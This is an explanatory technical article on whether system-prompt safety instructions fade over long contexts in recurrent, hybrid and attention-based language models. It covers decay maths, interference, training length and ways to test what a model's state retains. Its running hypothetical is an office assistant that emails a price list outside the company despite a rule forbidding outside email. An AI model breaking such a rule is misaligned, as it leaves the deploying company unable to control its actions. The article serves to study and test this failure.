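# Do safety instructions fade over long contexts in recurrent language models?

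## How recurrent, hybrid and attention-based models remember an instruction

A recurrent language model stores what it has read in a fixed-size memory, which it updates at every token (a unit of text that is, on average, slightly shorter than an English word). Transformers, the design behind most large language models so far, keep a separate record of every earlier token, so their memory grows with the text. Several model families released since 2025 combine the two designs, mainly because a fixed-size memory greatly reduces the computing resources needed to process long texts. This may make the models less safe, because people who deploy them control them largely through instructions at the start of the text, and a fixed-size memory may have to discard old content to store new content.

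Suppose a company sets up an office assistant. Its system prompt, the text placed before a conversation that tells the model how to behave, includes the line "Never send email to anyone outside the company." This is a safety instruction, a rule stated in the context that forbids or requires something for safety's sake. Over the day, the assistant is given contracts, mail threads, a spreadsheet and pages of search results, about 100,000 tokens in all, roughly the length of a novel. Late in the day, a supplier's message asks for the current price list, and the assistant has a tool that sends email. Whether it emails the list depends in part on whether some ten tokens from the beginning of the context still have any effect.

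A fixed-size memory makes it possible for such a rule to fade, but whether it does in a given model has to be measured. Nobody appears to have published a study comparing how matched recurrent, hybrid and attention-based models follow safety instructions as the text grows.

### A growing record and a fixed-size state

For each token, an attention layer computes three lists of numbers, the query, the key and the value. The key is something like the label on a file and the value its contents, while the query describes what the current token needs. A softmax-attention layer stores the key and value of every token it has processed. At token $t$ it compares the current query with all the stored keys, converts the scores into weights that sum to one, and outputs the weighted average of the values. Zhou, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *Attention Amnesia in Hybrid LLMs*, set this out in roughly the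 following form, where $A_{ts}$ is the weight that token $t$ gives to token $s$ and $d$ is the length of a key:

$$o_t=\sum_{s\le t}A_{ts}\,v_s,\qquad A_{ts}=\frac{\exp(q_t^\top k_s/\sqrt{d})}{\sum_{u\le t}\exp(q_t^\top k_u/\sqrt{d})}$$

At token 100,000, the attention layer's entries for the email rule are unchanged, because later tokens don't alter them. Keeping all the entries takes memory, and the layer must compare every new token with all the earlier ones, so the total computation grows with the square of the length.

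A recurrent layer has no list of entries. It has one matrix $S$, the recurrent state, and every token changes it. The simplest version that Zhou and colleagues give is

$$S_t=\operatorname{diag}(\lambda_t)\,S_{t-1}+k_t v_t^\top,\qquad o_t=S_t^\top q_t$$

The numbers in $\lambda_t$ lie between 0 and 1 and shrink whatever the state already contains; these are the retention factors. The product $k_t v_t^\top$ then adds the new token's contribution on top. To read from the state, the layer multiplies it by the current query. After a day's work the email rule survives only as one small part of a sum, shrunk by every retention factor since and mixed with the contributions of 100,000 later tokens. (How fast it shrinks is a calculation, and the next section does it.)

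Practical designs improve on this update. *Optimal Decay Spectra for Linear Recurrences* (Cao, 2026) gives a general form that covers several of them, including Mamba-2 and Gated DeltaNet, the two recurrent layers most relevant below. In both, the retention factor depends on the current token, so a layer can keep its contents through irrelevant text and clear them when the subject changes. Gated DeltaNet also subtracts what the state currently returns for a key before it writes a new value under that key, which reduces clutter. This selectivity could preserve an instruction or erase it. The update treats the system prompt like any other text, so the email rule lasts only if training has shaped the layer to retain that kind of content.

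Alibaba's model card for Qwen3.5-9B lists 24 recurrent layers, each with 32 heads (parallel copies of the mechanism) that work with vectors of length 128. Each head stores a 128-by-128 matrix, so the model's whole recurrent state is about 12.6 million numbers, however long the text is. The model's eight attention layers together store 16,384 numbers for each token, so they store more than the recurrent layers once the text passes 768 tokens. At 100,000 tokens, they store about 1.6 billion numbers, 130 times as many as the recurrent layers.

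The state's 12.6 million numbers are still more than enough to hold a ten-token rule in English. The state's size limits how much detail it can keep from the whole day's text, but how well it retains one sentence depends on what the updates do to that sentence.

### What a hybrid does with both

A hybrid model stacks both kinds of layer, most of them recurrent, and passes every token through all of them. Qwen3.5-9B has 32 layers in eight identical groups, each with three Gated DeltaNet layers followed by one softmax-attention layer. IBM's Granite-4.0-H models have a higher share of recurrent layers, with 36 Mamba-2 layers and four attention layers.

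The email rule can therefore remain available until the end of the day in two ways. It can persist in the recurrent states, or an attention layer can retrieve it from its record. These mechanisms are not fully separate, because each attention layer receives its input from the recurrent layers beneath it, which therefore affect both the entries it stores and the queries it uses to search them.

Published descriptions disagree about whether recurrent or attention layers should carry information from far back in the text. Soule and Bergmann, in IBM's launch announcement *IBM Granite 4.0*, assign global context to the Mamba-2 layers and use attention to parse local context in finer detail. Zeng, Feng and Chen (2026), in *Who Asks, Who Answers*, describe nearly the reverse, with recurrent layers compressing the past and softmax attention supplying exact information from earlier in the text. Zhou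 and colleagues treat the attention layers in their analysis as the only place where long-range recall happens. The research papers are the better guide here because IBM's account is a brief outline for customers.

But their account is based on a particular kind of task. In a typical prompt from Zeng and colleagues, the text contains a small dictionary with the entry "mango=wood" and ends by asking for the value of mango. Because the question contains the word the model has to look up, a matching query is easy to form. In our example, the supplier asks for a price list and mentions neither rules nor the company's boundary, yet the model must use that message to form a query that matches a standing rule about outside email. A hybrid could therefore be excellent at retrieving requested facts and still miss a prohibition that the message doesn't mention.

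### Which models have which design

Hybrids are now common among open-weight models. The layer counts of these models are public, and the table gives the layouts of some current and recent ones.

| Model | Recurrent layers | Attention layers |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-9B | 24 (Gated DeltaNet) | 8 |
| Qwen3.5-27B | 48 (Gated DeltaNet) | 16 |
| Qwen3.8-2.4T-A95B | 69 (Gated DeltaNet) | 23 |
| Qwen3.8-Flash-Next | 36 (Gated DeltaNet) | 12, sparse |
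| Granite-4.0-H-Micro, H-Tiny and H-Small | 36 (Mamba-2) | 4 |
| Granite-4.0-Micro | none | 40 |
| Granite 4.2 30B | none | 64 |

Qwen has used three recurrent layers for each attention layer in models of very different sizes. The pattern goes back at least to Qwen3-Next, according to Hugging Face's *Qwen3.5*, and in August 2026 Qwen used it in a model with 2.4 trillion parameters. The newest generation, Qwen4, switches the fourth layer of each group to sparse attention, according to SemiAnalysis' *Qwen3.8-Flash-Next*, which covers an open preview of the design. Sparse attention skips pieces of data that the model does not need for its answer, as Deutscher (2026) explains in *Alibaba launches Qwen4-Max with training, attention optimizations*. This matters for old instructions because the layer selects data after only a rough check. Qwen4-Max, from November 2026, runs only on Alibaba's cloud,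 but on 4 December the company released the weights of a small related model for local use, according to TechNode's *Alibaba opens Qwen4-35B-A3B with multimodal input and million-token context* (2026).

IBM's Granite 4.0 range is useful because it includes an attention-only model as well as hybrids. The model card for *Granite-4.0-H-Tiny* lists Granite-4.0-Micro, which has 40 attention layers, beside the three hybrids. Soule and Bergmann report that all the Granite 4.0 models share one training corpus and one post-training procedure. The models are similar but not exactly matched, because they differ in width and the hybrids lack the position signal that the attention-only model uses. IBM has not moved entirely to hybrids, as Vultr, a cloud provider, describes the later Granite 4.2 30B as a plain transformer with 64 layers.

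Zeng and colleagues also count NVIDIA's Nemotron-H and Moonshot AI's Kimi Linear among the released hybrids. The usual examples of purely recurrent models are Mamba, RWKV-7 and RetNet. The versions Cao trained have 180 and 440 million parameters, far fewer than Qwen's largest model. Bigger purely recurrent models exist, but none appear in the table, and anyone vetting a "recurrent" model in late 2026 will most likely be testing a hybrid. Applying findings about pure Mamba to a hybrid requires further argument, since a hybrid can fall back on its attention layers. For closed models such as Claude, GPT and Gemini, outside testers cannot start from the layer count unless the maker discloses it.

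### Four different things that people call fading

If the assistant sends the price list, "the instruction faded" fairly describes what the company sees, but at least four different events could have caused it.

The model may have lost the rule because the retention factors shrank its trace in the recurrent state until no query could recover it from the noise. Only recurrent layers lose information this way, so a hybrid model may do so even if its softmax-attention layers keep a complete record of the context.

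Alternatively, the information may still be in memory but go unused. The entries for the email rule are intact, but the supplier's message produces no query that matches them, or a sparse layer skips them. Zhou and colleagues identify one cause of this in hybrids. Further training on worked mathematical reasoning can alter the parts of an attention layer that form queries and keys, so that the layer favours nearby text and no longer reaches far back, even though the earlier entries are still there. A tester who saw only the sent email might well blame the recurrent layers, when the fault lay in the attention layers and came from training unrelated to memory.

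A model can also have a rule in its context and read it, yet follow other text instead. In softmax attention, this is partly because the weights sum to one. If all tokens scored equally, a ten-token rule would get 1% of the weight in a text of 1,000 tokens and 0.01% in a text of 100,000. To get half the weight, its tokens would need to score about 4.6 higher than the rest in the short text and about 9.2 higher in the long one. Trained layers do score tokens very unequally, so they can overcome this dilution, but the gap has to grow with the length of the text. The content of the later text can also make the model less likely to follow the rule. If the mail threads show forty employees writing to suppliers, the model has forty examples that conflict with a one-sentence rule. Attention-only models are as exposed to this as hybrids.

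A recurrent layer has no sharp boundary between a rule that is outweighed and one that is lost, because its readout is a sum in which the rule is one shrunken term among many. A tester can check whether some method still recovers the rule from the state, but the answer depends on how good the method is.

Finally, the rule may no longer be in the text the model receives, in which case no architecture can follow it. Software around the model often shortens a long history by cutting the oldest part or by compaction, which replaces earlier context with a summary that may omit the rule. Reminders in the model's own reasoning can also be removed. Qwen's card for Qwen3.5-9B advises developers to leave earlier reasoning out of the conversation history, and the supplied chat template does so automatically. If the assistant reminded itself of the email rule while reasoning in the morning, that reminder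 is gone by the next turn. Qwen3.8 keeps earlier reasoning by default. Two models with the same three-to-one layout may therefore differ in how long a rule seems to last simply because only one has its earlier reminders in context.

A useful first test is a recall probe, a question that asks the model to state its instruction. If an assistant recites the email rule correctly and then writes to the supplier anyway, it has not lost the rule. If it can't recite the rule, there are several possible causes. The easiest to check is whether the rule was deleted from the input, which can be done by reading the exact text the model received.

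### Rules in the context and refusals in the weights

All of this concerns rules that exist only in the context, but much of a model's safety comes from training. Developers train models to refuse certain requests, such as help with making a nerve agent, and this training changes the weights, the numbers that define the model. Because the weights stay fixed while the model runs and the dangerous request is usually recent, the model doesn't have to carry the refusal in its state across a long context. A long context might still weaken the refusal by changing how the model interprets the request, but that would be a different problem from memory decay.

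The email rule depends on both. Its content is only in the context, because no developer trained the model on this company's policy, but the general habit of obeying system prompts comes from training. A model without that habit can ignore a rule it remembers perfectly, so the choice of model version matters. IBM warns in its model card for *Granite-4.0-H-1B-Base* (2025) that the model "has not undergone any safety alignment". Soule and Bergmann list safety among the subjects of the later training for the post-trained Granite 4.0 models. If the base model breaks a rule after 100,000 tokens, it might also have broken it after 100 tokens, so the shorter context needs to be checked first.

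Overlap between training and the instruction misleads in the other direction, making it look as if the model remembers an instruction it has lost. If the company's rule had been "never explain how to make a nerve agent", the assistant would probably go on complying after losing all trace of the rule, because it would have refused anyway. A model has no trained reason to avoid emailing a price list to a supplier, so if the assistant doesn't send it, the instruction is the likely cause. Many real rules fall between these two cases. A model may be somewhat reluctant to give out a customer's home address even without an instruction, and only a run without the rule shows how much of that reluctance was already there.

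## Calculating how long a recurrent layer can hold an instruction

Suppose a recurrent layer's retention factor has the same value $w$ at every token. Each token that follows the email rule then multiplies what is left of the rule's contribution by $w$. After $s$ further tokens the remaining fraction is

$$w^s=e^{-s/\tau},\qquad \tau=\frac{1}{-\ln w}\approx\frac{1}{1-w}$$

Here $\tau$ is the timescale, the number of tokens after which 1/e of the contribution, about 37%, remains. The approximation holds for $w$ close to 1, and it shows that the timescale depends on the small gap between $w$ and 1. *Naju* (2026), a paper on a new recurrent layer, works through the case of $w=0.999$. The timescale is about 1,000 tokens, with 36.8% left after 1,000 tokens and 13.5% after 2,000. The contribution keeps shrinking at the same rate per token beyond the timescale, and after 10,000 tokens only 0.005%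 remains.

| Retention factor | Timescale (tokens) | Left after 1,000 | Left after 10,000 | Left after 100,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.99 | 99.5 | 0.004% | practically 0 | practically 0 |
| 0.999 | 1,000 | 37% | 0.005% | practically 0 |
| 0.9999 | 10,000 | 90% | 37% | 0.005% |
| 0.999977 | 43,000 | 98% | 79% | 10% |
| 0.99999 | 100,000 | 99% | 90% | 37% |

A layer needs a $w$ of about 0.999977 to keep a tenth of the email rule's original strength over the office assistant's day of 100,000 tokens. With a slightly lower $w$ of 0.9999, it would keep about 2,000 times less.

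Any cut-off for treating an instruction as lost is a convention. *Structured Memory for Edge Language Models* (2026) sets it at a thousandth of the instruction's original strength, which a constant decay factor reaches after 6.9 timescales. In the small model studied there, the most recent 256 or so tokens of a 512-token passage dominated the memory. If a constant factor reaches a thousandth after 256 tokens, its timescale is about 37 tokens.

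### Decay depends on what the filler contains

In most current designs the retention factor isn't constant. Mamba computes a positive number $\Delta_t$, the step size, from each token, and each channel (one of the many separate strands of the memory) has a fixed negative number $A$. The retention factor at token $t$ is $\exp(A\Delta_t)$. Multiplying the factors over everything that follows the rule gives

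$$\prod_{t=1}^{s}\exp(A\Delta_t)=\exp\Big(A\sum_{t=1}^{s}\Delta_t\Big)$$

So the sum of the step sizes replaces the number of tokens. Ben-Kish, Zimerman and colleagues (2024) explain in *DeciMamba* that when $\Delta_t$ is near zero, the layer ignores the token and leaves its memory unchanged, and that when $\Delta_t$ is large, the layer writes the token in strongly and shrinks the older content by a corresponding amount.

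In a channel with $A=-1$, two texts of 100,000 tokens each can weaken the email rule by very different amounts. If the text is boilerplate with an average step size of 0.00001, the steps add up to 1 and the rule keeps 37% of its strength. If it is a varied mix of mail with an average of 0.0001, the steps add up to 10 and the rule keeps 0.005%. A single token with a step size of 5 would remove more than 99% of everything before it. These step sizes are invented, but they illustrate why test designers can't infer decay from the length of the filler alone. Filler made of one repeated sentence could produce much gentler or much harsher decay than an ordinary day of work.

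Gated DeltaNet, the recurrent layer in the Qwen hybrids, has a similar gate. Feng, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *DAMI*, write the logarithm of its retention factor as

$$g_t=-a\,\ln\!\big(1+e^{z_t+b}\big)$$

where $a$ and $b$ are learned numbers belonging to each head and $z_t$ depends on the current token. They also give the usual recipe for choosing $a$ and $b$ at random before training, and this is enough to calculate where the heads begin. With $z_t=0$, the median head has a timescale of about 16 tokens, and only about one head in 75 has a timescale above 1,000.

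Cao trained a Gated DeltaNet model of 180 million parameters from the default starting point, and it could find a sentence hidden in a text of 4,096 tokens 86% of the time, even though those figures suggest that the layer would be useless for long instructions. Training can change $a$ and $b$, and the gate can also vary widely with the text. For small factors, lowering $z_t$ by 3 lengthens the timescale about twentyfold, and lowering it by 8 takes the median head from 16 tokens to nearly 50,000. Feng and colleagues found that the trained values of $a$ and $b$ in their Gated DeltaNet models correlated with the initial ones at about 0.93. A shift shared by all heads would not affect the correlation, so this is better evidence that the heads keep their order than that they keep their timescales.

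It is therefore better to run the model on the actual text and record $g_t$ in every head than to rely only on timescales read from the weights. Adding up each head's values from the end of the instruction to the point of interest, then exponentiating the sum, gives the fraction that survives shrinking in that head. In Gated DeltaNet, this fraction does not account for any loss from the layer's subtraction step.

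### Stacking layers does not remove the decay

A language model has dozens of layers with nonlinear steps between them, and one might hope that the stack as a whole remembers better than any one layer. Wang and Xue (2023), in *State-space Models with Layer-wise Nonlinearity are Universal Approximators with Exponential Decaying Memory*, proved that for one class of models it still loses information exponentially. (State-space models are the family of linear recurrences from which Mamba comes.)

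Their measure of memory works as follows. Switch the input from 0 to 1, hold it there, and see how quickly the output is still changing after a time $t$. For a single linear layer, that rate of change equals the influence of an input from a time $t$ earlier. Calling it $\rho(t)$, the theorem states that some positive constant $c_0$ exists for which

$$\lim_{t\to\infty}e^{c_0t}\rho(t)=0$$

$\rho(t)$ eventually falls faster than $e^{-c_0t}$. Stacking layers can slow the fall somewhat. In a purely linear example with two layers of nearly equal timescale, the influence behaves like $t\,e^{-t/\tau}$, which still falls toward zero because the exponential eventually shrinks faster than $t$ grows.

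The theorem makes three assumptions. The weights of the recurrence don't depend on the input. The recurrence is stable, meaning that old content shrinks. The nonlinear steps between layers are Lipschitz continuous, meaning that they can magnify a difference only by a limited factor. The last assumption is mild because common activation functions satisfy it. The first matters most here because Mamba and Gated DeltaNet both violate it. If their gates hold the retention factor close enough to 1 through a stretch of irrelevant text, the product of the factors across tokens need not shrink exponentially, or even approach zero. An exponential limit applies again only if the design keeps the factor below some fixed ceiling under 1 on every possible input.

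Even where the theorem applies, it gives no value for $c_0$. Models with timescales of ten tokens and ten million tokens both satisfy it, so it can't be used to predict whether the email rule lasts until the evening. For the gated case, the evidence is empirical. *Characterizing Mamba's Selective Memory using Auto-Encoders* (2025) cites earlier work in which the influence of a token in Mamba fell exponentially with distance.

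### Why reach tends to stop near the training length

Ben-Kish and colleagues argue that the length of the training texts mostly sets the timescales in a trained model. They trained 80-million-parameter Mamba models on several context lengths and measured how far back, on average, the last token drew its information. This distance grew with the length of the test texts, but much more slowly, so the share of the context in use dropped sharply.

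They then looked for the cause in a 130-million-parameter Mamba that had learned to find a five-digit code in texts of 2,000 tokens. Most of its layers worked on nearby text, where fast decay does no harm. Two layers near the middle of the second half carried information across the whole text, and in these the sum of the step sizes rose steeply as the test text grew past the training length. Training had only rewarded the model for retaining information over 2,000 tokens. On a document retrieval task, a model trained with 11 documents per input (about 2,000 tokens) identified the right document 65% of the time among 40, 25% among 80 and 0.3% among 160 (about 32,000 tokens).

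Ye, Xia and colleagues (2025), in *LongMamba*, found the same division inside a single layer. In a Mamba model trained on 2,000 tokens, some channels covered only nearby text and others covered all 2,000 tokens. When the text was 16,000 tokens long, the long-range channels did not extend to cover all of it.

Both groups tested the explanation by changing the decay. Ben-Kish and colleagues removed tokens with small step sizes before the long-range layers, because the decay from many small steps still adds up. Accuracy among 80 documents rose from 25% to 50%, and the model could find the five-digit code in texts of up to 128,000 tokens instead of 16,000. Ye and colleagues made only the long-range channels skip such tokens. They chose the cut-off so that the total decay over the long text matched that over a training text, and the method needed no further training. Ordinary Mamba models became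 very poor at predicting text beyond 10,000 tokens, while the modified ones remained usable at 60,000.

I would not read these repairs as clear proof that decay was the problem. To find the long-range channels, Ye and colleagues set a threshold for how much a channel retains over the training length, and picked whichever value gave the best accuracy. For Mamba-1.4B that value was $10^{-30}$, so a channel can count as long-range even if it retains practically nothing.

 

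Skipping tokens also keeps their contributions out of the memory, so some of the improvement may come from less interference rather than slower decay.

Lu, Huang and colleagues (2025) dispute the diagnosis more directly in *Mamba Modulation*, blaming the values of $A$ rather than the accumulated step sizes. In Mamba2-1.3B, the largest memory state in any layer grew about ninefold in magnitude between texts of 1,000 and 64,000 tokens, while the smallest shrank about ninefold, so vanishing was only part of the problem. They also note that an earlier method, which rescales the step sizes, sometimes worked best when it made them larger. Larger steps speed up decay, and it is hard to explain why that would help if lost information were the only problem. The two accounts overlap, since $A$ and $\Delta_t$ enter the retention factor only as a product. But $\Delta_t$ also sets how strongly a token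 is written, whereas rescaling $A$ changes only retention. Rescaling $A$ worked better in their experiments.

*Probing Length Generalization in Mamba via Image Reconstruction* (2026) concludes from the variety of explanations that the causes remain unclear. One of the rival explanations, discussed in the next section, is that the models forget too little. The problem is not limited to recurrent models. Ben-Kish and colleagues tested comparable transformers, which performed even worse than Mamba on texts beyond their training length.

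All these models were trained on texts of a few thousand tokens, far shorter than the texts used to train current hybrids, so 16,000 tokens is not a reliable limit for newer models. For a new model, it is useful to compare the length of its training texts with the length of the texts the company will use it on.

### Many timescales at once

A layer has many channels or heads, and they needn't all decay at the same rate. A sum of exponentials with different timescales can fall much more slowly than any one of them, and over a wide range it can imitate a power law, $s^{-\beta}$. The link is an exact identity:

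$$s^{-\beta}=\frac{1}{\Gamma(\beta)}\int_0^\infty \lambda^{\beta-1}e^{-\lambda s}\,d\lambda$$

Each $\lambda$ is a decay rate, the inverse of a timescale, and $\Gamma$ is the gamma function, which only supplies a constant here. A real layer has a finite number of channels, so a weighted sum replaces the integral. The table compares a power law with exponent 0.5, one channel with a timescale of 10,000 tokens, and a sum of nine channels. The nine channels have timescales of 1, 10, 100 and so on up to 100 million tokens, and each is weighted by 1.3 divided by the square root of its timescale.

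| Lag (tokens) | Power law | One channel | Nine channels |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 0.1 | 0.99 | 0.104 |
| 10,000 | 0.01 | 0.37 | 0.0103 |
| 1,000,000 | 0.001 | 4 × 10⁻⁴⁴ | 0.00098 |

Between 10,000 and a million tokens, an instruction's influence falls by a factor of ten under the power law and to practically zero in the single channel. The type of decay also affects learning. *Anti-Collapse Dynamics and the Emergence of Multi-Time-Scale Learning* (Livi, 2026) shows that the data needed to learn a dependence grows exponentially with its distance when influence fades exponentially, but only polynomially when it fades as a power law.

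Cao asks which set of timescales imitates a power law best with a given number of channels. The answer is geometric spacing, in which each timescale is a fixed multiple of the one before, as in the nine-channel example. (Cao's paper uses one symbol both for a rate and for its logarithm, so it's safer to think in timescales.)

Choosing decay rates at random works badly because it gives some channels nearly the same timescale and leaves gaps between others. On a scale where 1 means identical, two channels have an overlap of 0.94 if their timescales differ by a factor of 2, and 0.57 if they differ by a factor of 10. If a designer draws decay rates uniformly between 0 and 1, 99% of the channels also have timescales under 100 tokens.

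Spacing the rates linearly avoids duplicates but still wastes channels. Suppose 100 channels have evenly spaced rates and the slowest has a timescale of 10,000 tokens. The others have timescales of 5,000, 3,333, 2,500 and so on down to 100. Half of them fall between 100 and 200, and none are shorter than 100. Under Cao's error bounds, the number of channels needed for a given accuracy grows roughly with the logarithm of the context length if the spacing is geometric, so going from 1,000 to a million tokens about doubles it. With linear spacing, the number grows with the square root of the context length, so the same change multiplies it by about 32. The bounds contain unknown constants and describe large numbers of channels, so they can't show which spacing works better in a layer with 24 heads.

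For a standing safety instruction, a few very slow channels would be more useful than a well-balanced spread. Cao's argument starts from the observation that correlations in ordinary text fade roughly as a power law, so a memory that fades the same way is good for predicting ordinary text. But the ban on outside email is as binding after 100,000 tokens as after 100. At a lag of 10,000, the single slow channel in the table holds 37 times as much as the power law.

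### Timescales that grow with the text

A fixed set of timescales fits only one context length. If they run from 1 to a million tokens, half the channels are slower than the whole text so far at token 1,000, and past a million tokens no channel is slow enough. Cao's remedy, position-adaptive scaling, stretches the timescales as the text grows. With $N$ channels, channel $k$ has the timescale

$$\tau_k(t)=t^{(N-k)/(N-1)}$$

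at position $t$. Three channels would have timescales of 1, 10 and 100 at token 100, and of 1, 100 and 10,000 at token 10,000. The slowest always matches the length of the text so far.

The slowest channel's timescale grows with the text, so the channel forgets fastest early on, and those losses are permanent. At position $j$ its retention factor is $e^{-1/j}$. Multiplying these factors from position $t_0$ to position $t$ leaves a fraction of about $t_0/t$, so a rule at token 1,000 would keep about 1% of its strength at token 100,000. Cao's simpler formula would give 37%, but Cao restricts it to lags much shorter than the current position, which excludes a rule near the start of a long text. A fixed timescale of 2,048 tokens would leave only about $10^{-21}$, while a fixed timescale of 100,000 tokens would leave about 37%.

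Cao trained models with and without the new scheme on texts of 2,048 tokens. The table shows the percentage of correct answers, first without the scheme and then with it, in tests that hide one or more facts in distracting text.

| Model | Average over 18 tests | Easiest test at 4,096 tokens |
|---|---|---|
| Mamba-2, 180M | 6.3 → 18.8 | 0.2 → 2.0 |
| RWKV-7, 180M | 25.5 → 25.1 | 62.6 → 57.8 |
| Gated DeltaNet, 180M | 28.9 → 29.8 | 85.8 → 77.6 |
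| Mamba-2, 440M | 24.4 → 28.0 | 30.4 → 16.2 |

Average scores are higher with the scheme, mainly because of Mamba-2, whose ordinary timescales bunch together. Stretching the timescales should help most beyond the training length, but at 4,096 tokens, the only such length tested here, three of the four models did worse on the easiest test. The larger Mamba-2 did worse on five of the six tests at that length. In a separate experiment with two-layer models, where the number of facts grew with the text, the scheme usually helped at up to eight times the training length.

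Feng and colleagues tried geometric spacing without the position-adaptive part in models of about 100 million parameters. It raised average retrieval in Gated DeltaNet from 30% to 33%, while their own method reached 44%. Their method also spaces the timescales geometrically, from 1 to 4,096 tokens, but it first measures how the gates respond to real text and sets $a$ and $b$ to produce the intended timescales. It makes the gates more responsive in the middle layers than at either end. The result fits the earlier point that nominal timescales can be far from the actual ones, although each figure comes from a single trained model.

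### What a retention figure cannot settle

If the calculation shows that 1% of the email rule survives in some head, that may be enough for the model to follow it. Layers commonly rescale what they read from memory before passing it on, so a stored signal's absolute size matters less than its size relative to whatever else the same query retrieves. If nothing else in the day's text concerns outside email, a 1% signal can still determine whether the model sends the price list or declines. Interference can make even a 50% signal fail when thousands of later contributions overlap with it.

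*On the Importance of Gating* (Tong, Lotfi and colleagues, 2026) makes part of this precise in a simplified model. When the timescale $\tau$ is much shorter than the length $d$ of the stored vectors, the greatest distance at which the model can retrieve an item grows as $\tau\log(d/\tau)$. Two layers with the same decay can therefore differ in how far back they can retrieve an item, because longer vectors make items easier to tell apart. Slower decay doesn't always help, because it also lets distractors accumulate.

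A strong trace does not guarantee that the model will follow the instruction, because the model may never use the trace. The formula also counts only from the last time the information entered the memory, so if the assistant mentions the email policy in a reply at noon, the count restarts then. A higher layer can also store the information again when it receives it from a lower one.

In a hybrid, the attention layers keep their own record of the rule, so decay in a recurrent layer doesn't set an upper limit on what the whole model can recover. The decay still matters, though. Ye and colleagues applied their method to Zamba2-1.2B, a hybrid trained on texts of 4,000 tokens. At 16,000 tokens, the unmodified model averaged 7% on a set of retrieval and question-answering tasks. Changing only how its recurrent layers handled unimportant tokens raised the average to 32%.

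## Testing what the recurrent state still holds

To test whether a recurrent model can still retrieve early information from its state, researchers put a fact into a text and later ask the model for it. A model that fails may well have trouble with an early system prompt too. But the test measures only memory, so a model that passes could still disobey the prompt.

### How the tests work

The simplest test is passkey retrieval, which hides a number in filler text. In the version used in *Stuffed Mamba* by Chen, Zhang and colleagues (2024), the prompt starts with an instruction to find and memorize important information. A few sentences about green grass and blue sky then repeat until the text is long enough. A five-digit number appears somewhere among them, given twice with a request to remember it, and the prompt ends with a request for the number. Chen and colleagues varied the number's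 position and used texts of 1,000 to 256,000 tokens. The task is easier than a model's ordinary use, because the filler hardly varies and nothing in it resembles the number.

List recall is harder because the items look alike. In *Emergence of Primacy and Recency Effect in Mamba*, Airlangga, AlQuabeh and colleagues (2025) gave models up to 128 sentences such as "Mike likes Sara" and asked them to complete "Mike likes". Accuracy at each position shows whether a model recalls the first items best (primacy) or the last (recency).

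Instead of asking the question, testers can also multiply the retention factors, but the product leaves out the subtraction step in layers such as Gated DeltaNet. In *KDA+*, Zhang, Hao and colleagues (2026) used a replay that includes this step. They ran a model on a text, recorded its keys and gates, and recomputed the state with every write after the first 64 tokens set to zero. The resulting state holds only what remains of those 64 tokens, which is about the length of a short system prompt.

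That trace shrank in Gated DeltaNet and in Kimi Delta Attention, a related layer with a separate retention factor for each channel. It grew in the newer Gated DeltaNet-2, because that layer's erasing step can amplify some of what the state contains. The text came from a failed training run, so such growth may be unusual. In the full run, the state's contents collapsed into nearly a single direction before the numbers overflowed at token 52,736, so a larger trace is not always easier to read.

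### When a model forgets too little

Chen and colleagues tested the official Mamba-2 models, which they say were trained on texts of 8,000 tokens. All but the smallest found the passkey almost every time in texts up to that length. Beyond 16,000 tokens they did poorly or failed completely, even when the passkey was close to the end. Decay alone can't explain this, since it would remove old content and leave recent content readable.

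Chen and colleagues blame interference. Let $a_{i:t}$ be the product of the retention factors from just after token $i$ to token $t$. When the layer tries to recover what it stored at token $s$, it gets

$$o_t=a_{s:t}\,(k_s^\top q_t)\,v_s+\sum_{i\neq s}a_{i:t}\,(k_i^\top q_t)\,v_i$$

The first term is the stored item, and the sum is interference from everything else in the state. The interference disappears if the query is at right angles to all the other keys. But at most 128 keys with 128 dimensions can be at right angles to one another, so in a long text some keys have to overlap.

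Two random directions in 128 dimensions typically overlap by about 9%, so a single unwanted item barely interferes with reading the wanted one. If the state held 100,000 unwanted items at full strength, their overlaps would add up to about 28 times the strength of the wanted item. Real layers do better than this rough estimate because many tokens write only weakly to the state and the storage is divided among many heads.

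The retention factors fit this explanation. Chen and colleagues plotted eight heads from one layer, and in three of them the first token still had more than 0.997 of its strength after 8,000 tokens. If that rate held, the email rule would keep 96% of its strength over the assistant's day of 100,000 tokens, and $0.997^{125}$, or about 69%, after a million. The rate may not hold, since the factors depend on the text. But even a rule stored at nearly full strength can be unreadable, because the state also holds all the later text at nearly full strength.

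As a further check, Chen and colleagues made the model forget more without retraining it. One method multiplied every retention factor by 0.9999 and made every new write a quarter weaker. Another kept only the most recent tokens' contributions by subtracting the decayed older state from the current one. Both improved predictions beyond the training length, though the first worsened them on short texts.

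Either method would damage the state's memory of a system prompt. Over 100,000 tokens, the extra factor of 0.9999 would reduce the email rule's contribution to the state to about 0.005% of what it would otherwise have been. The second method would remove that contribution as soon as the rule fell outside the window. The model could still score better on a benchmark of ordinary text prediction.

A tester can tell decay from interference by placing the same fact near the start of the context in one run and near the end in another. If decay is the problem, the model should recall the fact only when it appears near the end. If interference is the problem, the model may miss it in both runs.

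### How training length affects forgetting

According to Chen and colleagues, these models never learned to forget because their states could hold everything in a training text. They trained a Mamba-2 with 370 million parameters on texts of 512 tokens. As training went on, the model got better at finding the passkey in texts of up to 512 tokens and worse at finding it in longer ones.

They then trained models of several sizes at many lengths. A model counted as having learned to forget if its loss (its prediction error) over a million tokens never exceeded twice the highest loss within its training length. The shortest training length that achieved this grew linearly with the state size $N$:

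$$T_{\text{forget}}=5.172\,N-4.469$$

The longest text in which a model found the passkey more than 95% of the time grew exponentially:

$$T_{\text{recall}}=4.756\,(1.365^{N}-1)-0.742$$

The paper doesn't give units, but its results fit if $N$ counts millions of stored numbers and both lengths are in thousands of tokens. The table applies the two formulas to four of the models.

| Mamba-2 model | State size (millions) | Training length needed to learn forgetting | Longest reliable passkey recall |
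|---|---|---|---|
| 85M | 2.4 | 7,900 | 4,500 |
| 130M | 4.8 | 20,400 | 15,700 |
| 370M | 12.9 | 62,200 | 258,000 |
| 780M | 19.3 | 95,400 | 1.9 million |

In tests, the 370M model found the passkey almost perfectly in 256,000 tokens after further training on longer texts. The 780M figures, however, are extrapolations, because Chen and colleagues lacked the computing resources to train that model at 128,000 tokens or more. They report that the 780M model still handled long texts poorly at training lengths below 128,000. That conflicts with a threshold of 95,400, unless they tried no length between 95,400 and 128,000.

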